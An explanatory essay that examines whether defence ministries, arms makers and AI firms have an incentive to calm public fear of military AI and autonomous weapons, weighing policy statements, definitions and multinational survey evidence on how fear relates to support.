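# Defence interests and the public portrayal of AI risk

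## What is claimed about defence interests and public fear of AI?

Military artificial intelligence is software that helps armed forces recognise objects, propose targets, steer drones and process paperwork. Its most disputed use is in autonomous weapons, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action. States have discussed such weapons since 2014 under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty on arms that are indiscriminate or cause excessive injury. The latest round ended in November 2026 with a decision to keep talking but no firm commitment to limits, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Meanwhile, scientists, campaigners and officials have argued in public about how worried people should be.

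Some people suspect that money and military advantage shape that argument. Defence ministries, armed services, arms makers, the technology companies that sell to them, and investors ("defence interests") want freedom to develop and use military AI. Public alarm could limit that freedom, because alarmed voters may ask for bans, smaller budgets or stricter oversight. The claim is that defence interests therefore discourage alarm about autonomous weapons and AI generally, and that people worry less than they otherwise would.

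The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy makes a broader version of the claim in *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021), aimed mostly at the AI industry. He compares AI researchers and executives who dismiss the dangers of their work to the tobacco and oil companies that denied the harm their products did. He says of states only that motivated misinformation "may also come from governments", and he gives no example there, so applying the claim to armed forces requires separate evidence.

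### Incentive, conduct and effect

The claim is that defence interests have an incentive to influence public fear of AI, that they act on it, and that their actions affect public opinion. A reader can accept the first part without accepting the other two.

Defence interests have an incentive to keep the public calm about AI only if alarm would harm them, and there is some historical evidence that it would. Kritski and Almeida (2026), in *Why Fear Matters in Governing Military AI*, argue that governance often follows when people perceive an extreme risk: fear of nuclear catastrophe built public backing for arms control, and pressure from scientists and governments led to the 1972 treaty against biological weapons. They want more fear of military AI for this reason. For the same reason, anyone who wants to keep the weapons could prefer a calm public. But a government's interests can change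 and come to favour the same outcome as alarm does. Stuart Russell (2022), a Berkeley computer scientist who campaigns for a ban on autonomous weapons, recalls in *Banning Lethal Autonomous Weapons* that President Nixon gave up American biological weapons in 1969 because he had become convinced that they would reduce American security.

Claims about conduct need a different sort of evidence, such as speeches, press guidance, internal emails and, above all, some way to compare what officials told the public with what they knew. Most such documents are American. Reassurance alone proves little, because it may be sincere and it may be correct. The Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, considers it plausible that AI will improve targeting accuracy and reduce unintended harm to civilians, though it also finds the legal rules unfinished. An officer who tells the public about these benefits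 may simply believe in them. The claim requires something closer to what the risk researcher Seth Baum calls politicised scepticism, meaning public doubt whose purpose is something other than better understanding.

An exchange in Geneva shows how hard it is to establish the purpose behind public claims about AI risk. In November 2017, Stuart Russell showed delegates to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) a short film about tiny drones that hunt people. The Russian ambassador angrily asked him, "Why are we discussing science fiction?" and said such weapons could not exist for another 25 or 30 years. Earlier that year, a Turkish manufacturer with government ties had unveiled the Kargu, a small armed drone, and a 2021 UN report described Kargus hunting down retreating fighters in Libya in 2020. This looks like a clear case of a government playing down a danger that already existed.

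But Russell also reports that around 2015 the campaigners for a ban, including Human Rights Watch and a group of 20 Nobel Peace Prize winners, estimated that autonomous weapons were 20 to 30 years away. His colleagues in robotics estimated 18 months at most. Britain's Ministry of Defence thought some degree of autonomy was "probably achievable now" in some scenarios, which was a more alarming estimate than the campaigners' own. The ambassador may have been protecting a Russian programme, or he may have picked up a wrong number that was in wide circulation. His remark alone is not enough to tell which.

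Evidence that official messaging changes people's views is even harder to get. A campaign to reassure the public may be well documented and still have no effect, and views can also change for other reasons. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, spent years advocating an international ban on lethal autonomous weapons. In 2026 he told NBC News that Ukraine's reliance on drones had made him more open to military AI (TechBriefly, 2026). If a poll found a similar shift across a whole population, researchers could easily credit official messaging for a change caused by news coverage. To separate the two, they need experiments, or surveys that compare people who saw the messages with people who did not.

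Calming public fear of AI also might not help defence interests. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a nine-country survey, found that people who saw more risk in AI tended to support military AI more, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted.

### Fear of what, exactly?

That survey result is less strange because fear of AI can mean different things. People can fear that their own country's autonomous weapons will kill civilians by mistake or make killing easier. They can fear losing a war to a rival with military AI. Or they can fear that advanced AI, civilian or military, will escape human control.

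These fears lead to different demands. People who fear their own country's weapons have reason to want them restricted, while people who fear a rival's have reason to want more spending and faster development. Fear of AI escaping control applies to the whole industry, including laboratories that have never sold to a military. The fears can also reinforce each other. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) warns that states that believe they are in a race may cut corners on testing and deploy unsafe systems, which would give their own citizens more reason to worry.

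The Pentagon's research office sponsored *Perspectives on Research in Artificial Intelligence and Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), a report by JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government. JASON noted "a growing public suspicion of AI, not always based on fact", especially about some military uses. It thought the public readily confused armed drones, which were then fully under human command, with futuristic killer robots. It was more dismissive of fears about losing control of AI, writing that most computer scientists considered talk of existential threats from AI "at best uninformed". It also saw no sign of a revolution in artificial general intelligence, meaning machines that could do any intellectual task a person can. But it took rivals seriously, and described AI as the key to a strategy for gaining a "unique, asymmetric advantage" over adversaries of nearly equal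 strength.

The JASON report is probably not politicised scepticism, although it calmed two fears and treated the third as a reason to invest. JASON drew its briefings largely from academics, and it quoted a panel of prominent AI researchers who also saw no imminent threat to humankind. It told its sponsor plainly that deep learning, the technique behind most recent progress, was weak on reliability, accountability and verifiability, which all matter greatly in a weapon. Scientists who wanted to soothe fears would have been tempted to leave that out. The report does show that a defence body can hold and publish this combination of views without apparent difficulty.

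Officials have also combined fear of American weapons with fear of other countries' weapons in their remarks. Robert Work, then the Pentagon's second-in-command, complained in October 2016 of "so much fear out there about killer robots and Skynet", the murderous computer network of the *Terminator* films. *The Pentagon's 'Terminator Conundrum'* (Perlongo, 2016) quotes the remark from a *New York Times* interview, along with Work's promise that in decisions over life and death "there will always be a man in the loop". In the same year, Work also said that the Pentagon might have to reconsider its refusal to delegate lethal decisions to machines, because authoritarian regimes might delegate them.

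Denying Skynet is easy because hardly any critic of autonomous weapons believes in it. Russell writes that a conscious, malicious Skynet has never been a real problem. He complains that the press keeps illustrating the subject with Terminators, which leads the public to think of autonomous weapons as science fiction. He worries instead about small quadcopters carrying a few grams of explosive, cheap enough for someone to release a million of them from a shipping container. Telling people that there will be no Skynet is truthful, but it may leave them less worried about the quadcopters, which nobody has mentioned.

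### What military AI does

Vague talk of "military AI" causes similar trouble, since the term covers systems that have little in common beyond the customer.

Target recognition is software that picks out vehicles, people or weapons in sensor images. The US Army's ATLAS project applied it to armoured vehicles to help human gunners. The news site Quartz reported this under a headline about turning tanks into "AI-powered killing machines". Breaking Defense, a trade publication, replied that the Army did not want such machines, but it also carried Russell's objection that a system which assists gunners could too easily replace them.

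A decision-support system is software that proposes targets or plans to people, who formally make the decision. During the war in Gaza, the Israeli military used one called the Gospel, which recommends buildings and other structures to bomb. A human analyst reviews each recommendation and decides whether to pass it on.

The Russian Lancet is a commonly cited case of autonomy in drones. It is a loitering munition, an aircraft that circles an area until it has a target and then crashes into it. According to *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025), the Lancet has been widely deployed in Ukraine and reportedly includes AI that can do the targeting.

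Military AI also includes tools for office work. In December 2025 the Pentagon announced GenAI.mil, a platform that gives its staff commercial chatbots for research, formatting documents and analysing images. Few people worry about such tools, and a claim that "most military AI is harmless" may depend on counting them.

With a decision-support system like the Gospel, a person sees the software's output and decides whether to attack, whereas an autonomous weapon like the Lancet makes the final choice itself after a person activates it. Russell compares autonomous weapons to chess programs. People write and start a chess program, but they do not choose its moves, and it soon reaches positions that nobody has seen before. The weapon likewise acts on what its camera picks up, which the operator could not have known at launch. None of this requires self-awareness. JASON made nearly the same point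 from the other side of the debate when it observed that "autonomy" can mean either free will or following a complicated set of rules, and that existing weapons have only the latter.

Governments have taken years to agree even on a description of lethal autonomous weapons. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the working draft of the CCW's expert group, describes such a weapon as a combination of weapons and other components that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention. The monitoring group Reaching Critical Will recorded that some delegations feared the word "identify" would narrow the scope. Presumably, they worried a state could then argue that a crude weapon that fires at anything warm does not identify its targets. The experts adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to a United Nations transcript. In another United Nations transcript,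 the chair explains that a weapon still falls under the description if soldiers give it only a class of targets and it picks the individual objects.

Such details matter here because the definition of a term can itself reassure the public. Britain for some time reserved the word "autonomous" for systems able to understand higher intent and orders, a standard that critics called unrealistic (World Economic Forum, 2018). Almost certainly no machine of that time met it. A ministry that defines the term this way can truthfully say that it has no autonomous weapons, whatever weapons it has. Similarly, when an official says of a decision-support system that "a human makes the decision", the statement may be accurate but leave out how long the human looked at the recommendation, or whether they could check it independently.

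### Who the defence interests are

It would be convenient if ministries, services, contractors and AI companies all wanted the same thing from the public. They don't.

Ministries set policy, ask legislatures for money and negotiate treaties, so a ban would bind them most directly. The armed services have to fight with the weapons and answer for the results. Russell, who has met senior officers from several countries, was struck by how seriously they take their responsibility for life and death. He also cites General Paul Selva, vice chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, who told Congress in 2017 that he did not think it "reasonable" to let a robot decide whether a person dies.

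Arms makers have to tell customers what their products can do, so the manufacturer of a self-guiding drone has some reason to advertise a capability that a diplomat from the same country would rather not discuss. But contractors also have reputations to protect. In 2016 Roger Carr, chairman of the British arms maker BAE Systems, called it "fundamentally wrong" to delegate kill decisions to machines and pledged that his company would never allow it. Carr's pledge and Selva's testimony fit poorly with a simple version of the claim, because both men granted that the public's fear had a sound moral basis while also giving the public a reason to worry less.

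AI companies with military contracts are in a different position because most of them earn their money elsewhere. In an interview carried by Space War in early 2025, Russell called the military market for AI "minuscule" compared with the consumer market. He was commenting on Google, which had just dropped the pledge to stay out of weapons work that it made in 2018, after employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme to analyse drone footage. Such a company may want to keep a weapons contract quiet, even when its client would happily publicise it, because staff can resign and customers can leave. Fear of AI in general could also hurt its main business far more than fear of drones. However, Anthropic warns prominently about advanced AI and has still sold its models to the Pentagon.

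The companies' role also matters because they get to make decisions about risk. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) objects that the military push for AI lets technologists judge how much risk is acceptable in matters of life and death, which governments and legislatures used to decide. Investors are less directly involved, but they profit when defence budgets grow. This gives them an obvious reason to dwell on what a rival is building and less reason to discuss what might go wrong at home.

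## What would armed forces and their suppliers gain or lose from public alarm?

Seth Baum, who runs a research group called the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, developed the idea of politicised scepticism in 2018. He was writing about superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people, and was thinking more of companies than of armies. Only some parts of his argument fit armed forces well.

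Baum begins with the tobacco industry. In December 1953, according to AlgorithmWatch's *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, executives of several US cigarette companies met because new scientific findings might lead the government to curb smoking. They decided to ask for more research rather than attack the findings directly. In 1969 a senior executive at Brown & Williamson, a cigarette maker, wrote in a private memo that "doubt is our product". Fossil fuel and chemical companies later used the same method. A company using it only has to persuade officials and voters that the scientific argument is still open, not win it.

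*Merchants of Doubt*, a book by Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway, covers second-hand smoke, acid rain and global warming. Teagarden (2018) notes in a summary that it also covers a defence programme, the Strategic Defense Initiative, which was President Reagan's planned shield against Soviet missiles.

In Baum's account, doubt about a risk becomes a political tool when regulation threatens somebody's profits. This tactic works best when there are already sincere sceptics to quote and research cannot soon settle the question. It also helps if the experts on the risk are the people building the product. Baum compares this to asking the agronomists who grow tobacco whether it causes cancer.

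Armed forces don't earn profits, but they can lose programmes because of public alarm. They can also quote sincere sceptics, such as the computer scientists who told JASON that talk of existential threats was uninformed. Uncertainty about weapons should be easier to resolve than uncertainty about superintelligence, because weapons exist and people can examine what they hit. However, the military often holds the test results and strike footage, and most of the people who can judge a secret weapon work for its owner or maker, so secrecy can prevent outsiders from answering questions they could otherwise resolve.

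Baum found only hints of politicised scepticism about AI. Some academics seemed to play down superintelligence to protect their field's reputation and funding, which had suffered when earlier grand predictions failed. He also named public intellectuals such as the psychologist Steven Pinker, whose motives he called undocumented, and executives such as Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook. In his summary, the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's *Superintelligence Skepticism As A Political Tool*, he judged that such doubt was used politically far less than doubt about climate change.

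That list doesn't include governments. Baum added them later the same year, in one sentence of *Countering Superintelligence Misinformation* (2018), as a potential source of disinformation. Yampolskiy cited that paper when he made his own remark about governments in 2021. Neither develops the point into an argument about armed forces.

Yampolskiy's main contribution is to argue that conflicts of interest make it hard for people whose careers, funding and stock options depend on unobstructed AI development to accept that their product may be unsafe, and that they reasonably fear small concessions will lead to a moratorium or a ban. This describes self-deception at least as well as lying. A colonel who has spent ten years on a drone programme may sincerely believe that the drone is safe, and in that case there will be no record of an intent to deceive.

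Critics of the Pentagon have come closer to a military version of the argument. The Pentagon issued its first directive on autonomy in weapons in 2012. According to The New Atlantis, the researcher Mark Gubrud thought arms makers would take it as a sign of support for autonomous weapons, although both professional soldiers and the public object to them. The 2023 revision added ethical principles but still did not forbid such weapons, and experts quoted in Breaking Defense's *DoD’s clarified AI policy flashes ‘green light’ for robotic weapons* (2023) read it as permission. These critics were complaining about a policy that sounds stricter than it is, whereas the tobacco companies Baum describes spread doubt about the danger itself.

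The AI industry now spends heavily on politics, whereas Baum noted in 2018 that sceptics of superintelligence were not running advertising campaigns. Fortune (2025) reported the launch of Leading the Future, a $100 million network of super PACs, which are US committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections. The network promised to oppose policies that "stifle innovation" or help China gain superiority in AI. Its donors include Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of Palantir, which sells software to the Pentagon. An offshoot, Build American AI, runs advertisements about legislation and does not have to disclose its donors, according to Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025). A rival network with money from Anthropic's chief executive supports tighter regulation. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, counted $50.7 million in spending by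 the two networks on the 2026 primaries, including $21.3 million for or against one candidate in New York.

The spending may have backfired. It made AI a more visible issue for voters, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026). By late October, only 5% of the super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Campaign finance observers told Sledge this was a response to public hostility. Most of the Republicans the super PACs backed lost, according to Stan's *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (2026). Although these campaigns were run by industry and not the military, a defence ministry could learn from them that loud campaigning draws attention to the subject. So if defence interests do discourage alarm, they probably do it quietly.

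### How fear could lead to limits

Kritski and Almeida write that fear of weapons that escape human control is useful because it can mobilise people to debate limits. Their examples of fear leading to limits are nuclear and biological weapons. They base their reasoning on the philosopher Hans Jonas, who argued in 1979 that it is easier to protect humanity by identifying evils to avoid than by identifying goods to achieve.

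Fear may get too much credit for restraint on chemical and biological weapons, though. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) suggests instead that states didn't much want these weapons, because they are unreliable, hard to control and often worse than conventional ones. Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues, who favour limits on autonomous weapons, likewise observe that banned weapons tend to be "both inhumane and not very effective". They think autonomous weapons are already too useful for states to accept a ban.

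*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) combines the two explanations. It lists conditions that make arms control more likely to succeed, including that "the perceived horribleness of a weapon outweighs its military value". (The others are a clear line between permitted and prohibited weapons, some way to check compliance, and a small number of states whose agreement is necessary.) Public alarm affects how horrible a weapon seems. Defence interests can respond by making the weapon seem less horrible, for example by stressing precision and human control, or more valuable, for example by pointing to what a rival is building.

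If Simmons-Edler and colleagues are right about how useful these weapons are, public fear alone will not get them banned, so armed forces and their suppliers have less reason to soothe the public. But states have accepted partial controls on their nuclear weapons, even though those weapons are extremely valuable to them, and Simmons-Edler and colleagues propose limits on the use of autonomous weapons and on their degree of autonomy. Public alarm seems most likely to matter for rules like these, which stop short of a ban.

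A person can also oppose such limits for honest reasons. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) favours treaties but reports the objections that the transparency they require can compromise a country's security and that, according to some scholars, arms control can make war more likely by weakening the balance of power. An official who accepts such objections has a reason to calm the public that is unrelated to his budget. Voicing doubts about the danger in order to calm the public would still be politicised scepticism.

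### Six interests and three kinds of alarm

The table shows how each kind of alarm would affect six things that defence interests want. The entries on budgets, deterrence and allied support are inferences from what these organisations need, and no documents support them.

| Interest | Alarm about their own weapons | Alarm about a rival's AI | Alarm about uncontrolled AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
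| Freedom from legal limits | Hurts: voters may ask for bans | Mostly helps: restraint looks one-sided | Hurts, unless new rules exempt the military |
| Access to engineers and suppliers | Hurts: staff and investors may refuse | Helps: the work looks necessary | Mixed: deters some people, attracts others who want safer systems |
| Budgets | Hurts, except for spending on testing | Helps | Unclear |
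| Deterrence | Helps if people fear the weapon's power, hurts if they fear malfunctions | Mixed: justifies a response, but makes the rival look strong | Mostly hurts: the weapon may seem unusable |
| Allied support | Hurts: allied voters may object to joint operations | Helps: allies want protection | Mixed |
| Soldiers' trust in equipment | Hurts if soldiers avoid good equipment, helps if it prevents blind reliance | Little direct effect | Similar to alarm about their own weapons |

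Alarm about a rival normally helps armed forces stay free of legal limits, because it makes restraint look foolish. But if both sides are afraid, they may start to negotiate. American and Chinese officials returned to talks about AI in May 2026. Kritski and Almeida say that both governments recognise the risks of advanced AI but neither is prepared to slow down.

The Pentagon needs engineers and suppliers who mostly don't depend on its business. According to *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts* (2025), Google alone is worth more than twice as much as the entire defence industrial base. The paper describes ethical worry as one prevailing explanation for AI companies' reluctance to take military contracts, but its case study suggests commercial reasons. Shield AI, a start-up, built autonomous quadcopters that look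 inside a building before soldiers enter. Investors held back at first, partly because they assumed the military already had something similar and partly because defence procurement is slow and less profitable than commercial work. If that is typical, calming the public would remove only some of the obstacles.

Suppliers' advertising can work against a ministry that wants a calm public, and it is not always accurate. Just Security notes that contractors often describe products in whatever terms win contracts, even when this leaves military personnel unsure what the products do.

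A legislature that fears a rival's drones will usually spend more on defence. If it fears its own country's drones, it can cancel them or pay for more testing, which at least keeps money in the programme.

A weapon deters an enemy only if the enemy believes it works. An armed service may therefore want its drones to frighten foreign generals but not voters at home, which is difficult because both groups can watch the same video. One solution is to describe the weapon as powerful but fully under control. Officials can describe a rival's weapons in less reassuring terms. Robert Work, who complained about public fear of Skynet, also used the Terminator films to think about competition with China and Russia. Reynolds (2023) observes that such references encourage people to imagine a world where only the other side has Terminators.

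If voters in allied countries are alarmed by American autonomous weapons, their governments may refuse to host the weapons or to share the data the weapons need. Fear of a common enemy makes cooperation more likely. Which fear is stronger will vary by country.

Some alarm would help armed forces when it comes to soldiers' trust in AI. Troops won't use a tool they distrust, but too much trust is also dangerous. Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the Pentagon office that rewrote the 2012 directive, thinks generals who over-trust their dashboards are a greater risk than killer drones, according to ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*. A competent service should want its own people to know exactly how a system fails, even if it would prefer to keep that information from outsiders.

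Defence interests would therefore want the public to fear their own weapons less and, for most purposes, a rival's weapons more. Their interest in public fear of uncontrolled AI is harder to predict. Such fear could lead to rules that cover everybody, but AlgorithmWatch argues that AI executives talk about existential risk as a deliberate strategy, in a break with the tobacco method. Baum suggested something similar in 2018, that companies might express concern about superintelligence to look responsible and so avoid regulation. A company that does this while selling to a military would benefit from public alarm that its customer might find inconvenient.

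### What should follow if the claim is true

If defence interests act on these incentives, several things should follow, and each could turn out to be false.

- Officials should describe similar systems differently depending on who owns them, as controlled at home and menacing abroad. If they apply the same standard to both, this prediction fails.
- Internal assessments should record more danger than public statements made about the same system at the same time. If the two match, there is no concealment to explain.
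- Reassurance should become more frequent around treaty sessions, budget votes and staff protests. If it mainly follows new test results, it is probably ordinary reporting.
- Companies with many civilian customers should be quieter about weapons work than companies that sell only arms.
- A supplier that warns about military uses of its own product should pay a price, while a supplier that warns about China should not.
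- Fear of AI should reduce support for military AI. If frightened people support it as much as calm people do, defence interests have little reason to calm them, and the nine-country survey *Beyond Killer Robots* already gives some reason to doubt this prediction.

Secrecy makes differences between internal and public assessments harder to interpret. An army that discovers a flaw in its drones has a good reason to hide it from an enemy who would exploit it, so its private and public descriptions would differ even if nobody cared about public opinion. A document is evidence that public opinion influenced what the army disclosed only if it shows that its author was worried about voters, employees or legislators, and not only about the enemy.

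### How much a statement or a memo can prove

In late 2017 Paul Scharre described the short film about killer drones that Russell had shown in Geneva as "very much science fiction". Scharre had led the Pentagon working group behind the 2012 directive and had since moved to the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, which reposted his article (CNAS, 2017). His comment doesn't show that the Pentagon was trying to soothe the public, because he would have written the same thing if he simply thought the film was wrong. He also didn't avoid uncomfortable facts. *Debating Slaughterbots and the Future of Autonomous Weapons* (2018), his final reply in the argument that followed, mentions that several non-state groups had launched mass drone attacks in the preceding weeks.

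Another reason sincere reassurance is common is that people who believed autonomous weapons were prohibited would have seen no need for the public to worry. A former Pentagon official recalls in War on the Rocks that many people inside the Pentagon believed this, while advocacy groups seemed to think it was stockpiling killer robots in the basement.

A likelihood ratio expresses how much a piece of evidence should change a person's mind. It is the probability of seeing the evidence if the suspicion is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the suspicion is false. To update a belief, one multiplies the odds by this ratio:

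$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{P(\text{evidence} \mid \text{concealment})}{P(\text{evidence} \mid \text{sincerity})}$$

Suppose a reader initially thinks there is a 20% chance (odds of 1 to 4) that a ministry is deliberately playing down a danger. All the numbers in this example are invented.

| Evidence | Probability if concealing | Probability if sincere | Likelihood ratio | Reader's belief afterwards |
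| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A reassuring public statement | 95% | 80% | 1.19 | 23% |
| A leaked memo proposing to hide a known danger from voters | 10% | 0.5% | 20 | 83% |
| No such memo comes to light | 90% | 99.5% | 0.90 | 18% |

The public statement tells us almost nothing about whether the ministry is sincere, because a sincere ministry would very likely make it too. The memo would be strong evidence of insincerity if it leaked. A leak is unlikely either way, but it is twenty times more likely if the ministry is insincere. Failing to find a memo is only weak evidence of sincerity, since most concealment would never leak.

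Officials repeat one another's talking points, so a second reassuring statement adds almost nothing to the first. Ten such statements would leave the reader's belief close to 23%. Treating them as independent would wrongly raise it to about 58%.

The result for the memo depends heavily on how often a sincere ministry would produce a similar one. People in large organisations write foolish emails that their superiors ignore. If a sincere ministry had a 2% chance of producing such a memo instead of 0.5%, the ratio would fall to 5 and the reader's belief would reach only 56%. The memo's value as evidence therefore depends on who wrote it, whether it is authentic, and whether anybody acted on it.

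### Motive and truth

Even proof of a motive would not settle whether the weapons are dangerous. Cigarettes would cause cancer even if every tobacco executive had been honest. Baum accepts this about AI. He takes no side on superintelligence, and he allows that the sceptics may be right and that politicised scepticism could even do good by preventing a harmful regulation.

People who warn about AI have interests too. Yampolskiy admits in his acknowledgements that, as an AI safety researcher, he would benefit if his field flourished. In a later survey of scepticism about AI risk, he and Vemir Ambartsoumean decline to comment on whether any sceptic has an ulterior motive and instead answer the sceptics' arguments.

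A person's motive affects how much weight to give their word. If an officer would call a drone reliable whether or not it was, his statement isn't evidence either way (its likelihood ratio is 1), and a listener should ignore it. Suspicious people easily make the mistake of believing the opposite instead. To judge the drone's reliability, the listener needs evidence that doesn't depend on the officer's word, such as the drone's error rate in independent tests.

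## Does fear of AI reduce public support for military AI?

In the nine-country survey *Beyond Killer Robots*, people who saw more risk in AI were slightly more willing to let the military use it. This survey is the most direct test of whether alarm about AI reduces public support for military AI.

The researchers, Andreas Jungherr, Antonia Schlude and Adrian Rauchfleisch, had the polling company Ipsos survey 9,000 adults online between 28 January and 2 March 2026, with 1,000 each in the United States, China, Taiwan, Britain, Finland, France, Germany, Italy and Spain. They preregistered the study, meaning they put their predictions on record before collecting the data so that they could not quietly change them afterwards.

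Respondents rated how appropriate they found six military uses of AI, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (completely). These are the average ratings in four of the countries:

| What the AI does | UK | Germany | US | China |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Finds enemy supply routes in satellite images | 5.08 | 5.33 | 5.22 | 5.50 |
| Recommends safe evacuation routes | 4.94 | 5.10 | 5.15 | 5.47 |
| Controls drones that disrupt enemy communications | 4.71 | 4.91 | 4.99 | 5.52 |
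| Identifies possible targets for future air strikes | 4.67 | 4.92 | 4.85 | 5.41 |
| Suggests attack options during combat | 4.45 | 4.80 | 4.83 | 5.40 |
| Detects and destroys enemy units without human intervention | 3.89 | 4.15 | 4.31 | 4.98 |

The last use was rated lowest in all nine countries, but its average fell below 4, the midpoint of the scale, only in Britain. Two features of the survey probably inflate its ratings. The question describes a defence system, and people might have rated an offensive one lower. The averages also leave out everyone who answered "cannot assess", and people with strong moral objections to autonomous weapons were more likely to rate none of the six uses. In France, 28.5% of the sample said they could not assess any of them.

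The researchers then averaged each person's six ratings and used a regression to estimate how strongly each attitude was associated with support, holding the other attitudes constant. Each attitude was measured on a 7-point scale.

| Attitude | Predicted link with support | Difference in support per extra point | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI benefits society | Positive | +0.45 | 0.43 to 0.47 |
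| AI is risky for society | Negative | +0.10 | 0.08 to 0.12 |
| Moral objection to machines deciding to kill | Negative | −0.01 | −0.03 to 0.01 |
| Hawkishness (acceptance of military force) | Positive | +0.17 | 0.15 to 0.19 |
| Confidence in the international order | Negative | +0.10 | 0.08 to 0.12 |
| Trust in major powers | Negative | −0.02 | −0.04 to 0.00 |

Perceived risk is only weakly linked to support for military AI. Someone who rates AI's risks at 7 supports military AI about 0.6 points more than an otherwise similar person who rates them at 1. The risk questions covered unemployment, losing control over our lives, the manipulation of voters and threats to humanity's existence, but not weapons. The finding is therefore about fear of AI in general, and someone who is afraid of their own army's drones might answer quite differently.

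When the researchers looked only at the system that destroys enemy units by itself, moral objection did lower support, by 0.13 per point, while perceived risk still went with higher support, by 0.15 per point. But moral objection was less decisive than one might expect, since Americans gave an average of 6.05 to the statement that machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control, and still gave 4.31 to a machine that does roughly that. Perhaps "enemy units" made them think more of vehicles and drones than of people.

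### What the correlation leaves open

The survey compared different people at one point in time. It didn't test whether making people more afraid changes their support, so it can't show that alarming the public would help armed forces.

*Beyond Killer Robots* offers two explanations for the surprising link between perceived risk and support for military AI. People who think AI is dangerous may also think that rivals are building it, and conclude that their own country needs it. Or a high risk rating may just indicate that someone considers AI important. A third possibility is that some people pick high numbers whatever the question. This would make support appear more strongly linked to both perceived risk and confidence in the international order, the two results that were the opposite of what was expected.

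A further problem is that the figure for risk compares people who see equal benefits in AI. Real alarm is unlikely to leave people's view of the benefits alone. Suppose a scandal raises someone's perceived risk by one point and lowers their perceived benefit by half a point. If we treat the regression figures as causes, which the design doesn't strictly allow, their support changes by

$$0.10 \times 1 - 0.45 \times 0.5 = -0.125$$

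The fall in perceived benefit outweighs the effect of the fear. With these figures, any fall larger than about 0.22 points makes the total negative.

An American poll fits this reading. In March 2026, YouGov's *Many Americans think AI companies should be able to limit how US military uses tools* (2026) asked whether AI companies should be able to restrict military use of their products. People who expected AI to harm society sided with the companies by 52% to 18%, while those who expected it to do good narrowly sided with the military, by 45% to 40%. The question about AI's overall effect combines benefits and risks, which the nine-country survey measured separately. Party loyalty may explain some of the gap, because liberals are more pessimistic about AI and Democrats backed the companies by 64% to 10%. People can also want companies to set limits without objecting to military AI itself.

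Trends over time don't suggest that alarm about AI reduces support much. According to a Fox News poll, the share of American voters concerned about AI rose from 56% in 2023 to 66% in March 2026. Liberty Nation's *Five take aways from the Reagan National Defense Survey* quotes a Reagan Institute survey in which the share who called more AI in US military systems a good idea also rose, from 20% in 2023 to 27% in 2025. These were different surveys of different people, and wars in the meantime could have raised support by themselves.

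### Fear of a rival's weapons

The evidence on rivals is better because some of it is experimental. In *AI on the Battlefield?* (2025), DiGiuseppe, Paula and Rommel surveyed 2,500 Americans and told some of them, chosen at random, that other countries were already developing lethal autonomous weapons. Those who were told this supported the weapons more, and because they were chosen at random, the information very likely caused the difference.

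Support rose whether the other countries were rivals or allies. Fear is therefore unlikely to explain the whole increase, since few Americans would feel threatened by an ally's drones. Some people may find a weapon more acceptable once other countries have it.

DiGiuseppe and colleagues also found that competition from other countries did not change support for global cooperation to limit AI on the battlefield. This counts against one entry in the earlier table of incentives, which was based on the assumption that alarm about a rival makes restraint look foolish. On this evidence, a defence ministry that warns about a rival may win support for its own weapons, but the public may still want a treaty.

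Gallup found a similar shift with a simpler method in a spring 2025 survey of 3,128 adults, run with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank concerned with American competitiveness in technology. *American Views on AI, National Security in 5 Charts* (Vigers and Lall) reports that 48% of Americans opposed developing AI-enabled autonomous weapons and 39% supported it. When Gallup asked them to suppose that other nations developed such weapons first, 53% supported it and 32% opposed it. Axios' headline, *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025), names China, but Gallup's summary mentions only other nations.

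Who the enemy is may have little effect on public support for military AI. In *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues ran an experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China in which the opponent was either a terrorist group or an aggressive state, and found no significant difference in support. In the nine-country survey, people who distrusted Russia supported military AI slightly more in Finland, Germany, Italy and Spain (by roughly 0.05 per point). Distrust of China had no clear link with support in any country, even Taiwan.

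### Fear of one's own weapons

Campaigners against autonomous weapons have long cited polls that show majorities on their side. In Ipsos' *Six in Ten (61%) Respondents Across 26 Countries Oppose…* (2019), a poll from late 2018, 61% opposed the use of such weapons and 22% supported it. Opposition was 56% in January 2017 and 62% across 28 countries in December 2020, according to Human Rights Watch's *Killer robots survey shows opposition remains strong* (2021). India was the main exception in 2018, with 50% in favour. Two-thirds of opponents said machines should not be allowed to kill, and 45% worried about technical failures.

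Ipsos ran these polls for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. In the 2018 question, Ipsos told people that the weapons would select and attack targets without human intervention and that the United Nations was reviewing them, but gave no military reason for having them. This is a fair way to measure opinion of the weapons in principle, but a government that wanted them would give reasons for having them.

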